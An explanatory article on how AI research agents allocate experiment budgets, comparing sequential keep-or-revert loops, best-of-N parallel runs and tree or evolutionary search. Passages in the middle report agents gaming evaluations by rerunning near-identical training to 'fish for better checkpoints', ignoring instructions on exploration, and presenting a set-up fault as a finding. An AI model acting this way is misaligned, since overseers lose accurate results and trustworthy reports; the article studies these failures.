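# Parallel Exploration, Tree Search and Sequential Refinement in AI Agents That Do Machine-Learning Research

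## How machine-learning research becomes a search problem

A research agent is a language model with tools for editing code, running it and reading the output. People use these agents for problems such as making a neural network more accurate or faster to train. Two earlier methods of automating this work, hyperparameter tuning and neural architecture search, look for good settings within a range that a person has fixed beforehand. Models that can write programs don't need such a range, and *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt et al., 2025) presented an early agent that searches the space of code directly. Many later agents work on the same principle.

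Every experiment takes time and money, so whoever builds such an agent has to decide how it should spend a fixed budget. The agent can refine a single solution until the budget runs out, make several attempts in parallel and submit the best, or keep every solution it has tried and move between them. The best choice depends partly on the task and partly on what counts as the budget.

### The loop

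Suppose an agent has to lower the error of a small image classifier, a network that sorts thumbnail photographs into ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The agent starts with a working training script whose network gets 12% of the images wrong. It proposes a change, such as mirroring half of the training images to give the network more varied examples. It edits the script and runs it, which trains a new network for an hour on one GPU, the type of chip that does most neural-network training. An evaluation program then tests the network on images that were not in its training data and reports an error of 11.1%. Based on this result, the agent decides whether to keep the change and build on it, undo it, or go back to some earlier version. Then it proposes another change.

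A *candidate* is a complete version of the script that can run and get a score. An *operator* is a kind of step that makes a new candidate. Drafting writes a script from nothing, debugging repairs one that crashed, and improving modifies one that works. In AIDE, the model must make exactly one "atomic" change per improvement, such as a different optimizer, so that the cause of any change in the score is obvious. Some agents also merge parts of two candidates. The *search policy* is the rule that decides which existing candidate to work on next.

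*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) divides an agent's design into five parts: a scoring function, a rule for selecting candidates, a set of operators, a rule for choosing among the operators, and a rule for when to stop. This division lets an experimenter change one part, leave the others alone, and find out which part was responsible for a gain.

Machine-learning research can be treated as a search problem if a script's score depends on the script and not on how the agent came to write it. Jiang and colleagues make this assumption. They state the goal as finding the script *s* with the highest value of *h*(*s*), where *h* runs the script and returns its score, and they call *h* stateless. The agent can therefore drop a candidate, work on another and return to the first later without its score having changed. For neural networks the assumption is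 only roughly true, because training involves random numbers and the same script gets a slightly different score each time.

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain et al., 2026) describes a single step as three choices: the parent candidate to start from, the hypothesis to test, and the code that implements it. In the example, the parent is the original script, the hypothesis is that mirrored images add useful variety, and the code is the edited script. An agent that works sequentially doesn't choose the parent, since it always starts from the latest candidate.

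### What the agent carries from step to step

After forty experiments, an agent has a *workspace*, which is the set of files it has produced (scripts, logs, perhaps some notes). It also has a *session*, which is the conversation so far, including the reasoning behind each attempt ("wider layers didn't help, so the bottleneck is probably the data"). *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., 2026) represents an agent's state as a pair (*W*, *C*), workspace and conversational context, because a designer can copy or delete one without changing the other. Some agents don't have a long session, such as AIDE, which builds a fresh prompt at each step from one candidate and a short summary of the earlier ones.

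We also need to distinguish two scores. The agent receives the *validation score* after each experiment, while the *test score* measures the final result on data that play no part in the search. These data are held back because a long search selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a hundred candidates all have a true error of 10%, and the evaluation program scores each on 5,000 images. Chance alone would typically move each measured error by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, and the luckiest candidate would score near 8.9% if the chance errors were independent. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the bias is always in the winner's favor.

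Experimenters guard against this in different ways. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent only validation results, then runs the candidate with the best validation score once on the test set. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and splits the labelled data the agent would normally have into three parts: 80% for training, 10% for the scores that guide the search, and 10% for picking the final candidate afterwards. The agent sees the search scores but never the correct answers used to compute them, which makes the scores harder to game.

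### Twelve experiments in three shapes

Suppose the agent can run at most twelve experiments. Here are three ways to arrange them, with arrows and branches from each candidate to the candidates made from it.

```
One line
start → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9 → 10 → 11 → 12

Four separate lines
start → A1 → A2 → A3
start → B1 → B2 → B3
start → C1 → C2 → C3
start → D1 → D2 → D3

A tree (numbers give the order of the experiments)
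start
├── 1
│   ├── 4
│   └── 5
├── 2
│   ├── 6
│   │   ├── 8
│   │   │   └── 11
│   │   └── 9
│   └── 7
└── 3
    └── 10
        └── 12
```

In the single line, the agent has eleven earlier results when it plans experiment 12, ten when it plans experiment 11, and so on. Over the whole run, that makes 0 + 1 + … + 11 = 66 uses of an earlier result. Up to twelve changes can accumulate in the script. If the agent undoes a failed change, the session still contains a record of the failure. The drawback of the single line is that every later experiment builds on whatever the agent happened to try first.

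Splitting twelve experiments into four separate lines of three gives four first ideas instead of one, but no line can stack more than three changes. The agent planning the last experiment of a line also has only two earlier results to go on, compared with eleven in a single line of twelve. Added up over all twelve experiments, the number of earlier results available to the planning agent falls from 66 to 12. If the agent in line A finds that doubling the width of the network exhausts the GPU's memory, the agents in B, C and D can each waste an experiment finding the same thing.

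The tree sits somewhere in between. Its longest chain has four changes (2, 6, 8, 11), and at experiment 10 the agent returns to candidate 3, which it had left alone since the first round. Exactly where the tree falls depends on how much information the agent has at each step, which the drawing doesn't show. If the model gets only the direct ancestors of the candidate it is working on, the total is 14, hardly better than separate lines. If it gets a summary of every earlier experiment, as in AIDE, the total is 66 again. Toledo and colleagues designed more selective operators. When improving a candidate, the model gets only the previous attempts to improve that candidate, which should push it towards something different. When repairing one, it gets the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it doesn't undo and redo the same fix.

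Giving a model a longer record of past attempts doesn't automatically improve its work. The model may learn from the record or simply repeat its pattern, and counting results isn't enough to tell which.

### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose two of the twelve experiments remain. The agent's best candidate is a convolutional network, the traditional design for images, with 8.9% error. The agent also tried a small transformer once, with default settings, and got 14%. Adjusting the convolutional network's learning rate would probably lower its error by a tenth of a point or two. This is *exploitation*, using the remaining experiments where results are already good. Going back to the transformer would be *exploration*. Its error would probably stay above 8.9% but might fall well below it.

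Scores alone are a poor guide here, because a score measures both the idea and its execution. Juneja and colleagues give the example of an untuned transformer scoring below an older type of network on a sequence-modelling task. A search policy that relies on scores alone will keep refining the older network, even if the transformer would score higher after some tuning.

Cai and colleagues treat the two simplest shapes as the extremes of this trade-off. They call giving a whole budget *B* to one run pure exploitation, and giving *B*/*N* to each of *N* independent runs pure exploration. This distinction is useful but a little too simple. An agent on a single run can still explore, for example by replacing its convolutional network with a transformer at experiment 7, and four parallel agents with the same model and instructions may well all start with the same idea, such as mirroring the images.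 Toledo and colleagues attribute the balance to the search policy, the operators and the memory together, which seems more accurate, because an operator that permits only small changes will limit exploration even when the search policy favors it.

### What counts as the same budget

A claim that one strategy beats another "for the same budget" is incomplete without the unit in which the budget is measured. In the classifier example, each experiment takes an hour of training. The single line has one GPU, and the four separate lines have one GPU each. The error values are again invented.

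| | One line | Four separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 12 | 12 |
| GPU-hours | 12 | 12 |
| Elapsed time | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Best validation error at the end | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Best validation error after 3 hours | 10.2% | 9.4% |

A researcher who matches the number of experiments or the GPU-hours will correctly report that the single line won by 0.9 points, while one who has to deliver a classifier in three hours will correctly report that the four lines won by 0.8. If all four GPUs are available for the full twelve hours, each of the four lines can run twelve experiments. The best of four full-length lines will, on average, have a validation score at least as good as that of a single line, so the result of a comparison that matches only elapsed time is largely decided in advance.

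The same number of experiments can cost different amounts of money. At every step of a long session, the model has to process the conversation so far, so later experiments cost more than early ones. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a programming-contest problem. Thirty further proposals in an agent's existing session cost $6.66 in model fees, about twice the $3.44 for thirty proposals from a fresh session that started from the same best candidate.

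The studies that compare strategies measure budgets in different units. Zou and colleagues count steps, where a step is one run of the task's validation command. They leave the model's thinking out of the count so as not to penalize agents that deliberate more. Given the same 100 steps, the agents in their experiments averaged between 0.93 million and 2.29 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Cai and colleagues instead budget in credits that depend only on tokens. Each run gets between 6,000 and 100,000 credits, or roughly $60 to $1,000 at about 100 credits to the dollar. One of their tasks asks for the smallest image classifier that reaches a set accuracy, and the GPU time spent training it doesn't count against the budget.

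When an agent has more than one GPU, the GPU-hours it uses can exceed the elapsed time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that an agent that runs one experiment at a time gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks. Their system uses eight GPUs at once, so it can use 192 GPU-hours within a 24-hour limit, or 24 GPU-hours in three hours.

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud GPUs, published a case in which the better set-up depends on the unit of comparison. The company gave one coding agent 16 GPUs and a language-model training script with a five-minute limit per run, and the agent submitted about 910 experiments in roughly eight hours. According to the company's simulation, a single GPU would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same best score. The 16 GPUs were therefore nine times faster but used more GPU-hours, 128 against 72. The 72-hour estimate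 may be too high. The 16 GPUs ran about 90 experiments an hour against 10 for the single GPU, which is also a ratio of nine, so the company seems to have assumed that an agent working one experiment at a time would need just as many experiments. Such an agent could read each result before choosing the next experiment and might need fewer. The model fees came to about $9 and the GPUs to about $260, so a budget in tokens would have covered about 3% of the bill.

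Whether there is an effect at all sometimes depends on the unit. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents that could reuse code and notes from earlier, related tasks. On average, reusing this material made the agents more efficient at a fixed budget, but only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under controls that included matching the number of candidates.

### Two kinds of test

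Many comparisons of search strategies use MLE-bench. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built it at OpenAI from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The data include images, text and signals. An agent gets the description and data for a competition and must produce a file of predictions. In the standard set-up, it has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. The benchmark's code scores the file and looks up where that score would have placed among the human entrants.

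Medals follow Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on how many teams enter. The top 40% earn at least a bronze when there are fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 when there are 250 to 999, and the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. The *medal rate* is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Three runs on each of the 75 competitions make 225 attempts, so 45 medals would be a rate of 20%. Because full evaluations are expensive, many researchers use a subset, most often MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated least complex.

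The medal rate is easy to understand but rather coarse. In a field of 2,000 teams, place 200 earns a bronze medal and place 201 earns nothing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore prefer the *percentile rank*, (*N* − *R*)/(*N* − 1) × 100 for place *R* among *N* entries, which is about 90 for both places. The medal rate also fails to distinguish between two kinds of agent. An agent with a 40% rate can be one that always wins a medal in the same four competitions out of ten and never in the rest, or one that has a 40% chance in every competition. Repeated attempts would help the second agent a great deal but not the first.

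In the other kind of test, the agent has to improve a published research method. FML-bench has 18 such tasks in ten areas of machine learning, each built on a public codebase. One starts from MoCo, a method for learning from unlabelled images, which reaches 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Zou and colleagues score an agent by its improvement on the test set divided by the distance between the best and worst possible values of the task's metric. An agent that reached 80% would get (0.80 − 0.756)/(1 − 0) = 0.044. An agent whose final candidate does worse than the baseline on the test set gets zero, the same score as one that changed nothing.

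## Sequential refinement of a single solution

The simplest way to use a research budget is to keep one script and improve it one change at a time. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent uses this method to improve how a small language model is trained. If a change improves the validation score, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

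### How autoresearch works

A person writes the instructions in a plain text file, and the agent edits only the training script. It can change the network's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the network's weights) or any of the settings. According to the website Garry's List, every training run lasts five minutes whatever the agent has changed, and is scored by validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. Language-model error is more often averaged per token, but what counts as a token depends on the model's vocabulary, so measuring per byte keeps scores comparable when the vocabulary changes.

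The analyst Janakiram MSV named this combination of one editable file, one testable metric and a fixed time limit "the Karpathy Loop", according to Fortune (2026). In outline, it works like this:

```
record = score of the starting script
repeat:
    think of one change and edit the script
    save the edited version
    train for five minutes and read the score
    if the run crashed:
        try a few repairs, then give up on the idea
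    if the score is better than the record:
        keep the version; record = new score
    otherwise:
        return to the last version kept
    write the result in the log
```

*Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, estimates that a cycle takes about five to seven minutes including start-up. At that rate, an agent can run roughly 70 to 95 experiments in an eight-hour night. The log has a line for each experiment with its score, memory use, a short description and whether the agent kept it.

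Karpathy's autoresearch uses greedy hill-climbing. The course notes *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* call its selection rule "elitist keep-or-revert". "Elitist" is a term from evolutionary search, and it means that the best solution so far always survives. Such rules are much older than language models, and Fortune reports that some critics thought Karpathy had added little. But his agent can rewrite the script itself, which conventional tuning programs can't do.

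In an early session in March 2026, the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a reduction of 2.8%. It did this partly by changing the weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small during training, and the weights' initial values. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the agent used the same validation score to choose which changes to keep.

### Losing streaks

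Long stretches without a gain are normal in sequential refinement. Suppose each change has probability *p* of helping, independently of the others. The chance that the next *W* changes all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*W*. On a task where one change in five helps, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1%. On a task where one in fifty helps, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

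| | Rich task (*p* = 0.2) | Poor task (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of experiments per gain | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that the next 20 all fail | 1.2% | 67% |
| Chance that the next 50 all fail | 0.001% | 36% |
| Failures in a row needed to push the chance below 5% | 14 | 149 |
| Expected gains in 100 experiments | 20 | 2 |

Twenty failures in a row on the rich task are therefore a fairly good sign that something has changed. The agent may have used up the easy improvements, or it may keep proposing versions of the same bad idea. On the poor task, fifty failures are only weak evidence that the script is finished. If we thought beforehand that the script was equally likely to be finished (*p* = 0) or still improvable at *p* = 0.02, there would be a 27% chance after fifty failures that it was still improvable. A script with *p* = 0.02 has a less than 5% chance of failing every time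 only after 149 attempts, which take about 15 hours at six minutes each, or six days if each experiment takes an hour.

So a fixed rule such as "give up after 20 failures" can't suit both tasks. Even on the rich task, it will sometimes end the search too early. The 1% applies to one particular stretch of 20 experiments, and a long run contains many such stretches. In 500 experiments with *p* constant at 0.2, we should expect about one streak of 20 or more failures by chance.

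The poor task also makes single runs hard to judge. An agent with *p* = 0.02 has a 13% chance of finding nothing in 100 experiments, so two identical agents can finish with quite different results.

In practice, *p* tends to fall as the easy changes run out, and long runs often plateau. The attempts also aren't independent, since twenty small adjustments to the learning rate are closer to one failed idea than to twenty. Juneja and colleagues observed that a model asked for its next hypothesis usually returns a small tweak of this kind. The formula is therefore most useful as a check on intuition. A streak of failures that looks like a dead end may be ordinary bad luck, and a streak of near-identical attempts may be weaker evidence about the task than its length suggests.

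### Changes that make things worse first

Greedy hill-climbing can't pass through a temporarily worse solution. In the earlier image classifier example, a convolutional network has 8.9% error and an untuned transformer has 14%. Suppose four rounds of tuning would lower the transformer's error to 12%, then 10.5%, 9.3% and finally 8%. The agent never starts tuning, because it returns to the convolutional network as soon as it measures the 14% error. To reach 8%, it would have to write the transformer and all four rounds of tuning as a single edit, without seeing any intermediate results.

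According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent tries to fix a crash a few times before giving up. It makes no such attempt when a script runs but trains badly, although the cause may be just as easy to fix.

Juneja and colleagues give an example from a competition on recordings of brain activity, in which a lower score is better. An image-recognition network applied to pictures of the signals scored 0.557. Swapping in a different network gave 0.702, and adding more varied training data gave 0.565. A keep-if-better rule would discard both changes, and an agent looking only at the scores might conclude that the whole approach couldn't be improved further. But the training logs showed that the validation error was still falling when both runs ended, so the networks hadn't trained for long enough. Further work on the same general approach brought the score to 0.467. The two worse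 scores were therefore poor evidence against the approach, though the changes themselves may not have been good ones.

The five-minute limit in autoresearch creates a similar bias. A larger network may learn more slowly and be worse after five minutes, even if it would be better after an hour. The agent is searching for the script that trains best in five minutes on its hardware, and some of what it finds may not carry over to longer training.

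### False gains from noise

The other structural weakness comes from random variation between runs of the same script. The agent compares each new score with the best one so far, so a score that was high by luck can become the one later changes have to beat.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the current script's true score and recorded score are both 0.9800 bits per byte, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.0010. The agent tries a change that makes the script slightly worse, with a true score of 0.9805, but by luck the run measures 0.9785. That is two standard deviations better than the true score. Luck at least that good happens in about 2% of runs, so we would expect it once or twice in a night of 80 experiments. The agent keeps the change, and the record is now 0.9785.

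Next, the agent finds a real improvement worth 0.0010. The true score falls to 0.9795, which is still above the record, so the agent will accept the improvement only if this run is lucky too, a chance of about 16%. If the agent had rejected the earlier change, the same improvement would have lowered the true score from 0.9800 to 0.9790, and the chance of acceptance would have been about 84%. The false gain has made the script worse and also causes the agent to reject most of the small improvements that follow. On average, the agent would need to find about six improvements of this size to accept one.

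The agent still accepts large improvements, so the problem is worst late in a run, when the remaining gains are about as small as the noise. One remedy is to run each apparent winner a second time and record only the second score. In the example, the second run would probably score close to 0.9805 and expose the mistake. Since most changes fail, the extra runs would use a small part of the budget. Running every candidate four times and averaging the scores would halve the noise, but cut the number of ideas the agent can test to a quarter.

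An agent can also produce false gains on purpose. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better method for further training an existing language model. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know. When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to score well by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

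Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch excluded the reruns and adjusted for slower training, and it seems to be copied from earlier methods. These agents weren't running autoresearch, but autoresearch's acceptance rule would also reward reruns. With the noise level in the example above, the best of 20 runs of an unchanged script would score about 0.0019 better than the script's average.

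### Leaving the decision to the agent

Dropping the fixed rule might avoid these problems. An agent that works in one long session can decide when to backtrack. It can tune a transformer for a few experiments before judging it, repeat a suspicious measurement, or return to a version from several hours ago. This is still sequential refinement, but the agent's judgment replaces the comparison of two scores.

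So far, agents have often used this freedom badly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that dropped their most ambitious research targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats to their existing findings and kept pursuing unpromising directions. The sample is small, but neither agent had an acceptance rule that could explain why it got stuck.

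They also ignored explicit instructions on how much time to spend exploring. This matters for autoresearch because its keep-or-undo rule is also a written instruction that the agent has to carry out. A designer who wants to be sure the agent follows the rule can move the comparison and the undo step into ordinary code.

Agents can also give up too early. In a later part of the tests that Owen and Bye describe, Epoch gave the same task to newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. The method had already worked for its inventors, so the problem was more likely the implementation than the idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model in the tests by building on a partial version of SDPO.

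Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a broader test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. An agent with these habits that is refining a single solution will probably stay close to where it started, even with plenty of budget left. But most of Epoch's tasks had no single score to improve, and a loop like autoresearch at least forces the agent to keep trying.

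Forcing an agent to keep trying doesn't ensure that it learns the right lesson from each result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit too low for the models it was evaluating. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities, when it was a fault in its own set-up. In a keep-or-undo loop, a mistake like this would produce a bad score, and the agent would discard a possibly good idea.

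### The case for a single line

The main advantage of sequential refinement is that gains accumulate. Twenty changes that each lower the error by 0.5% lower it by 9.5% together. The agent also tests each change on top of all the changes it has already kept. If two improvements interfere, for example because they prevent the same problem in different ways, the agent finds out when it tries the second. Agents working on separate lines might each find one of the two, and somebody would then have to merge them and test whether the combined script was any better.

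Sequential refinement also has few parts that can fail. The search state is just a script, its earlier versions and a log. If the agent's session is interrupted, a new agent can continue from the last version kept. A person can read the accepted changes in order and rerun any that look doubtful, which is harder when the final script combines code from many branches.

Experiments by Juneja and colleagues suggest that this simplicity hurts performance less than one might expect. They used the autoresearch instructions as their sequential baseline on 22 tasks, with three eight-hour runs per task, and compared it with other methods, including a tree search based on the agent of Toledo and colleagues. The sequential agent's average best validation score was better on ten tasks, worse on eleven and equal on one. On a language-modelling task, it lowered the loss from 4.673 to 3.986, while the tree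 search failed to improve on the starting script. Many of the other differences are too small to mean much with only three runs per task.

When the sequential agent lost to the tree search, it sometimes lost by a wide margin. On MountainCar, a task in which a program learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill, its average reward was 45, against 81 for the tree search. On Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, it averaged −0.076 with a standard error of 0.327, while the tree search averaged 0.247 with a standard error of 0.003. The three sequential runs on Blotto must have ended with very different scores, so relying on a single run would have been risky.

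## Independent parallel runs and when splitting the budget pays

Runs of the same agent can end with very different scores, as the three sequential runs on Blotto did. One remedy, called *best-of-N*, is to divide the budget between N separate runs and submit the candidate with the best validation score. A run that gets stuck on a bad first idea wastes only its own share of the budget, but each run is shorter and can't use the others' results.

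Separate runs can also use hardware that a single agent would leave idle. In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU on MLE-bench. Its medal rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.7% on one GPU, a difference within the margin of error, and they found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. This advantage of separate runs has probably shrunk since then, as the agent in SkyPilot's test kept 16 GPUs busy on its own.

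### The first AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for automating whole research projects. The system starts from a small working training script, thinks of research ideas, tests them in separate runs and writes a paper about each one.

A language model first generated about fifty ideas one at a time, with access to its earlier ideas so that it could avoid repeating them. It rated each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searched the literature and discarded any that were too close to published work. Each remaining idea got its own short sequential run, in which a coding assistant called Aider planned and ran experiments. Aider could revise the plan after each result, for up to five rounds, and retry a failed experiment up to four times.

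In the original design, the model could also see reviewers' scores for earlier ideas before it proposed the next one. Lu and colleagues dropped this feature because waiting for the scores would have prevented them from testing ideas in parallel. They saw no fall in the papers' average review score. This is only weak evidence that the feedback was useless, because the average can stay the same while the best paper gets worse, and the goal of a search is usually to find the best one.

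Many of the lines produced no finished paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 154 ideas in three research areas into 83 papers, and GPT-4o turned the same number of ideas into 45. A reviewer program based on GPT-4o scored the papers on the scale of a leading conference, where accepted papers average about 6. In one area, Sonnet's 38 papers averaged 3.82, and the best scored 6.0.

Best-of-N relies on this gap between the average and the best, but part of the gap was probably luck. The reviewer program had a balanced accuracy of 65% when deciding whether to accept or reject human papers, where guessing would give 50%. Some good experimental results were also false. In language modelling, a few ideas lowered the error by leaking information about the text the network was supposed to predict. Taking the best of many results favors such mistakes, since a broken experiment can easily have the best score.

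*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system that writes its own starting code and tests each idea with a tree search. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one paper scored above the average acceptance threshold. They had picked out the most promising outputs at every stage.

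### The break-even condition

We can estimate when splitting a budget should help. Suppose that higher scores are better, and that the scores of runs with budget *B*/*N* have an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, which we call the spread. Suppose also that doubling a run's budget raises its average score by *g*.

A single run with the whole budget *B* has log₂*N* more doublings than each short run, so its average score is *μ* + *g* log₂*N*. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* short runs has an average score of *μ* + *e*σ, where *e* is the average distance of the best of *N* draws above the mean, in standard deviations. Splitting therefore pays when

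*e*σ > *g* log₂*N*, or σ > *g* × (log₂*N*) / *e*.

| Number of runs | Average lead of the best run (*e*σ) | Loss from shorter runs | Spread needed to beat one run | Spread needed to beat half as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | *g* | 1.8*g* | 1.8*g* |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 2*g* | 1.9*g* | 2.1*g* |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 3*g* | 2.1*g* | 2.5*g* |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 4*g* | 2.3*g* | 2.9*g* |

Going from one run to two adds 0.56σ to the expected result, while going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.34σ, and each doubling subtracts *g*. Splitting the budget among more runs therefore requires a larger spread in their results to be worthwhile, and for any given spread, splitting beyond some number of runs lowers the expected result. If the spread σ is 2*g*, two runs beat one by 0.13*g* on average, four beat one by only 0.06*g*, and eight do worse than one.

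In the image classifier example, with invented numbers, a run of 12 experiments has an average error of 9.0%. Each doubling of the budget lowers the error by 0.3 percentage points, so a run of 48 experiments averages 8.4%. If the 12-experiment runs have a spread of 0.8 points, the best of four averages about 8.2%, so splitting the budget is better. If the spread is 0.4 points, the best of four averages about 8.6%, so the single long run is better.

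To use this rule, a designer needs estimates of *σ* and *g*, which take several runs to get. Rough estimates are often enough, because the thresholds for 2 to 16 runs are all close to twice the gain per doubling. If the results of identical runs typically differ by much less than the gain from doubling the budget, it's better not to split it.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that short and long runs have the same spread, which is often false. All the runs start from the same script, so at first there is no spread. If differences build up through independent luck, the spread grows with the square root of a run's length, and a run a quarter as long has half the spread. Because the formula depends on the spread of the short runs, a designer who measured it on full-length runs would then need a value above 3.9*g*, instead of 1.9*g*, to justify splitting the budget in four.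 But if every long run eventually reaches the same ceiling, short runs will differ more than long ones, and measuring full-length runs will understate the spread.

The gain per doubling isn't constant either. It falls when a run reaches a plateau, which makes splitting more attractive for large budgets. It can be very high for small budgets, because an agent may need several experiments just to get a script working. Splitting 48 experiments among 16 runs leaves three for each, and some may never produce a usable candidate.

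Real scores aren't normally distributed. Crashed and badly trained networks create a long tail of poor results, which increases the standard deviation without making the best run any better. If there is also a limit to how good a script can be, the best of 16 runs will fall short of 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

The source of the spread matters too. Consider the poor task from the discussion of losing streaks, where one change in fifty helps, and suppose all the gains are the same size. A single run of 100 experiments finds two gains on average. Four runs of 25 also find two in total, but only the best of the four scripts is kept, and it contains about 1.2 gains on average. Other numbers give the same result, because the long run is equivalent to four blocks of 25 experiments. It keeps the gains from all four blocks, while best-of-four keeps only those from the luckiest block.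 If gains simply add up and finding one doesn't depend on what came before, splitting can't beat a single long run, however much luck varies.

Splitting the budget can pay off when returns diminish, which the formula assumes by holding the gain per doubling constant. Splitting also helps when an early choice has lasting effects. A run that begins with a convolutional network may never try a transformer, and forty more experiments on the first design may not make up for this. Four runs offer some protection if they begin with different designs, but very little if they all make the same first choice and differ only in when they find a good learning rate.

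### Choosing the winner

The derivation also assumes that we can recognize the best run, but in practice we have only validation scores to choose by. If the noise in these scores is as large as the real differences between the runs, the expected gain from choosing the highest score falls by 29%, and the spread needed to justify a four-way split rises from 1.9*g* to 2.7*g*.

Published results for repeated attempts often use a measure that avoids this problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has made *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them won a medal, then

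pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains no medal. With 4 medals in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 45% and pass@8 is 96%.

Pass@k therefore gives the result of best-of-N with a judge that always recognizes a medal-winning file. A real agent has to submit one file without knowing its test score. If the validation scores were pure noise, an agent choosing among eight attempts would win a medal 25% of the time. With useful but imperfect validation scores, its chance is between 25% and 96%.

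Chan and colleagues reported pass@k on MLE-bench for two models using the AIDE agent. Both models are now more than two years old. The last column below shows the calculated pass@k each model would have had if every attempt at every competition had the same chance of a medal.

| Model | Medal rate with one attempt | Pass@k | Pass@k if all competitions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 17.0% (6 attempts) | 42% |
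| o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% (8 attempts) | 77% |

Repeated attempts roughly doubled both medal rates. But the results are far below the last column, because the medals were concentrated in certain competitions.

Each of these attempts could last up to 24 hours, so six attempts could use 144 hours rather than splitting a single 24-hour budget. Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 hours for a single attempt, and it won medals in 11.8% of competitions. Four ordinary attempts would take roughly the same time, up to 96 hours, and their pass@4 must be at least 13.7%. This lower bound follows from the figures for one and six attempts, because each extra attempt in the pass@k formula adds no more than the one before it.

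This slightly favors four separate attempts over one long one, but the comparison isn't fair. Pass@4 counts a success if any of the four attempts succeeds, while AIDE had to choose which solution from the long run to submit. Chan and colleagues found that the long run's medal count occasionally fell as the hours passed, because AIDE chose imperfectly. They also ran each competition only three times by default, so a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

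### Testing hundreds of ideas

In the extreme form of parallel exploration, each run is a single experiment. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a batch of ideas in plain English, uses a language model to turn each into code, and runs all the experiments on a large GPU cluster.

One task was to train a small language model, based on the public nanoGPT code, to the lowest possible validation loss in 25 minutes. The other was to improve GRPO, a method for training a language model by rewarding correct answers, so that a small model would solve more mathematics problems after a fixed training time.

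Taking the best of 50 ideas improved on both starting points. On the mathematics task, the best idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. On nanoGPT, the best idea from Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237, a much smaller improvement.

Si and colleagues then compared best-of-N with an evolutionary search, in which the model learns from earlier batches. After the initial batch, each new batch had two parts. For one, the model received ideas that had beaten the starting script and wrote variants combining their strengths. For the other, it received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The two parts were equal at first, and the share of variants grew in later batches.

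GPT-5 worked on nanoGPT in batches of 80 ideas. The researchers compared evolutionary search after one, two and three batches with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. The two methods had similar scores after the first batch, as expected, because the search had no earlier results to learn from. From the second batch onward, evolutionary search was clearly better.

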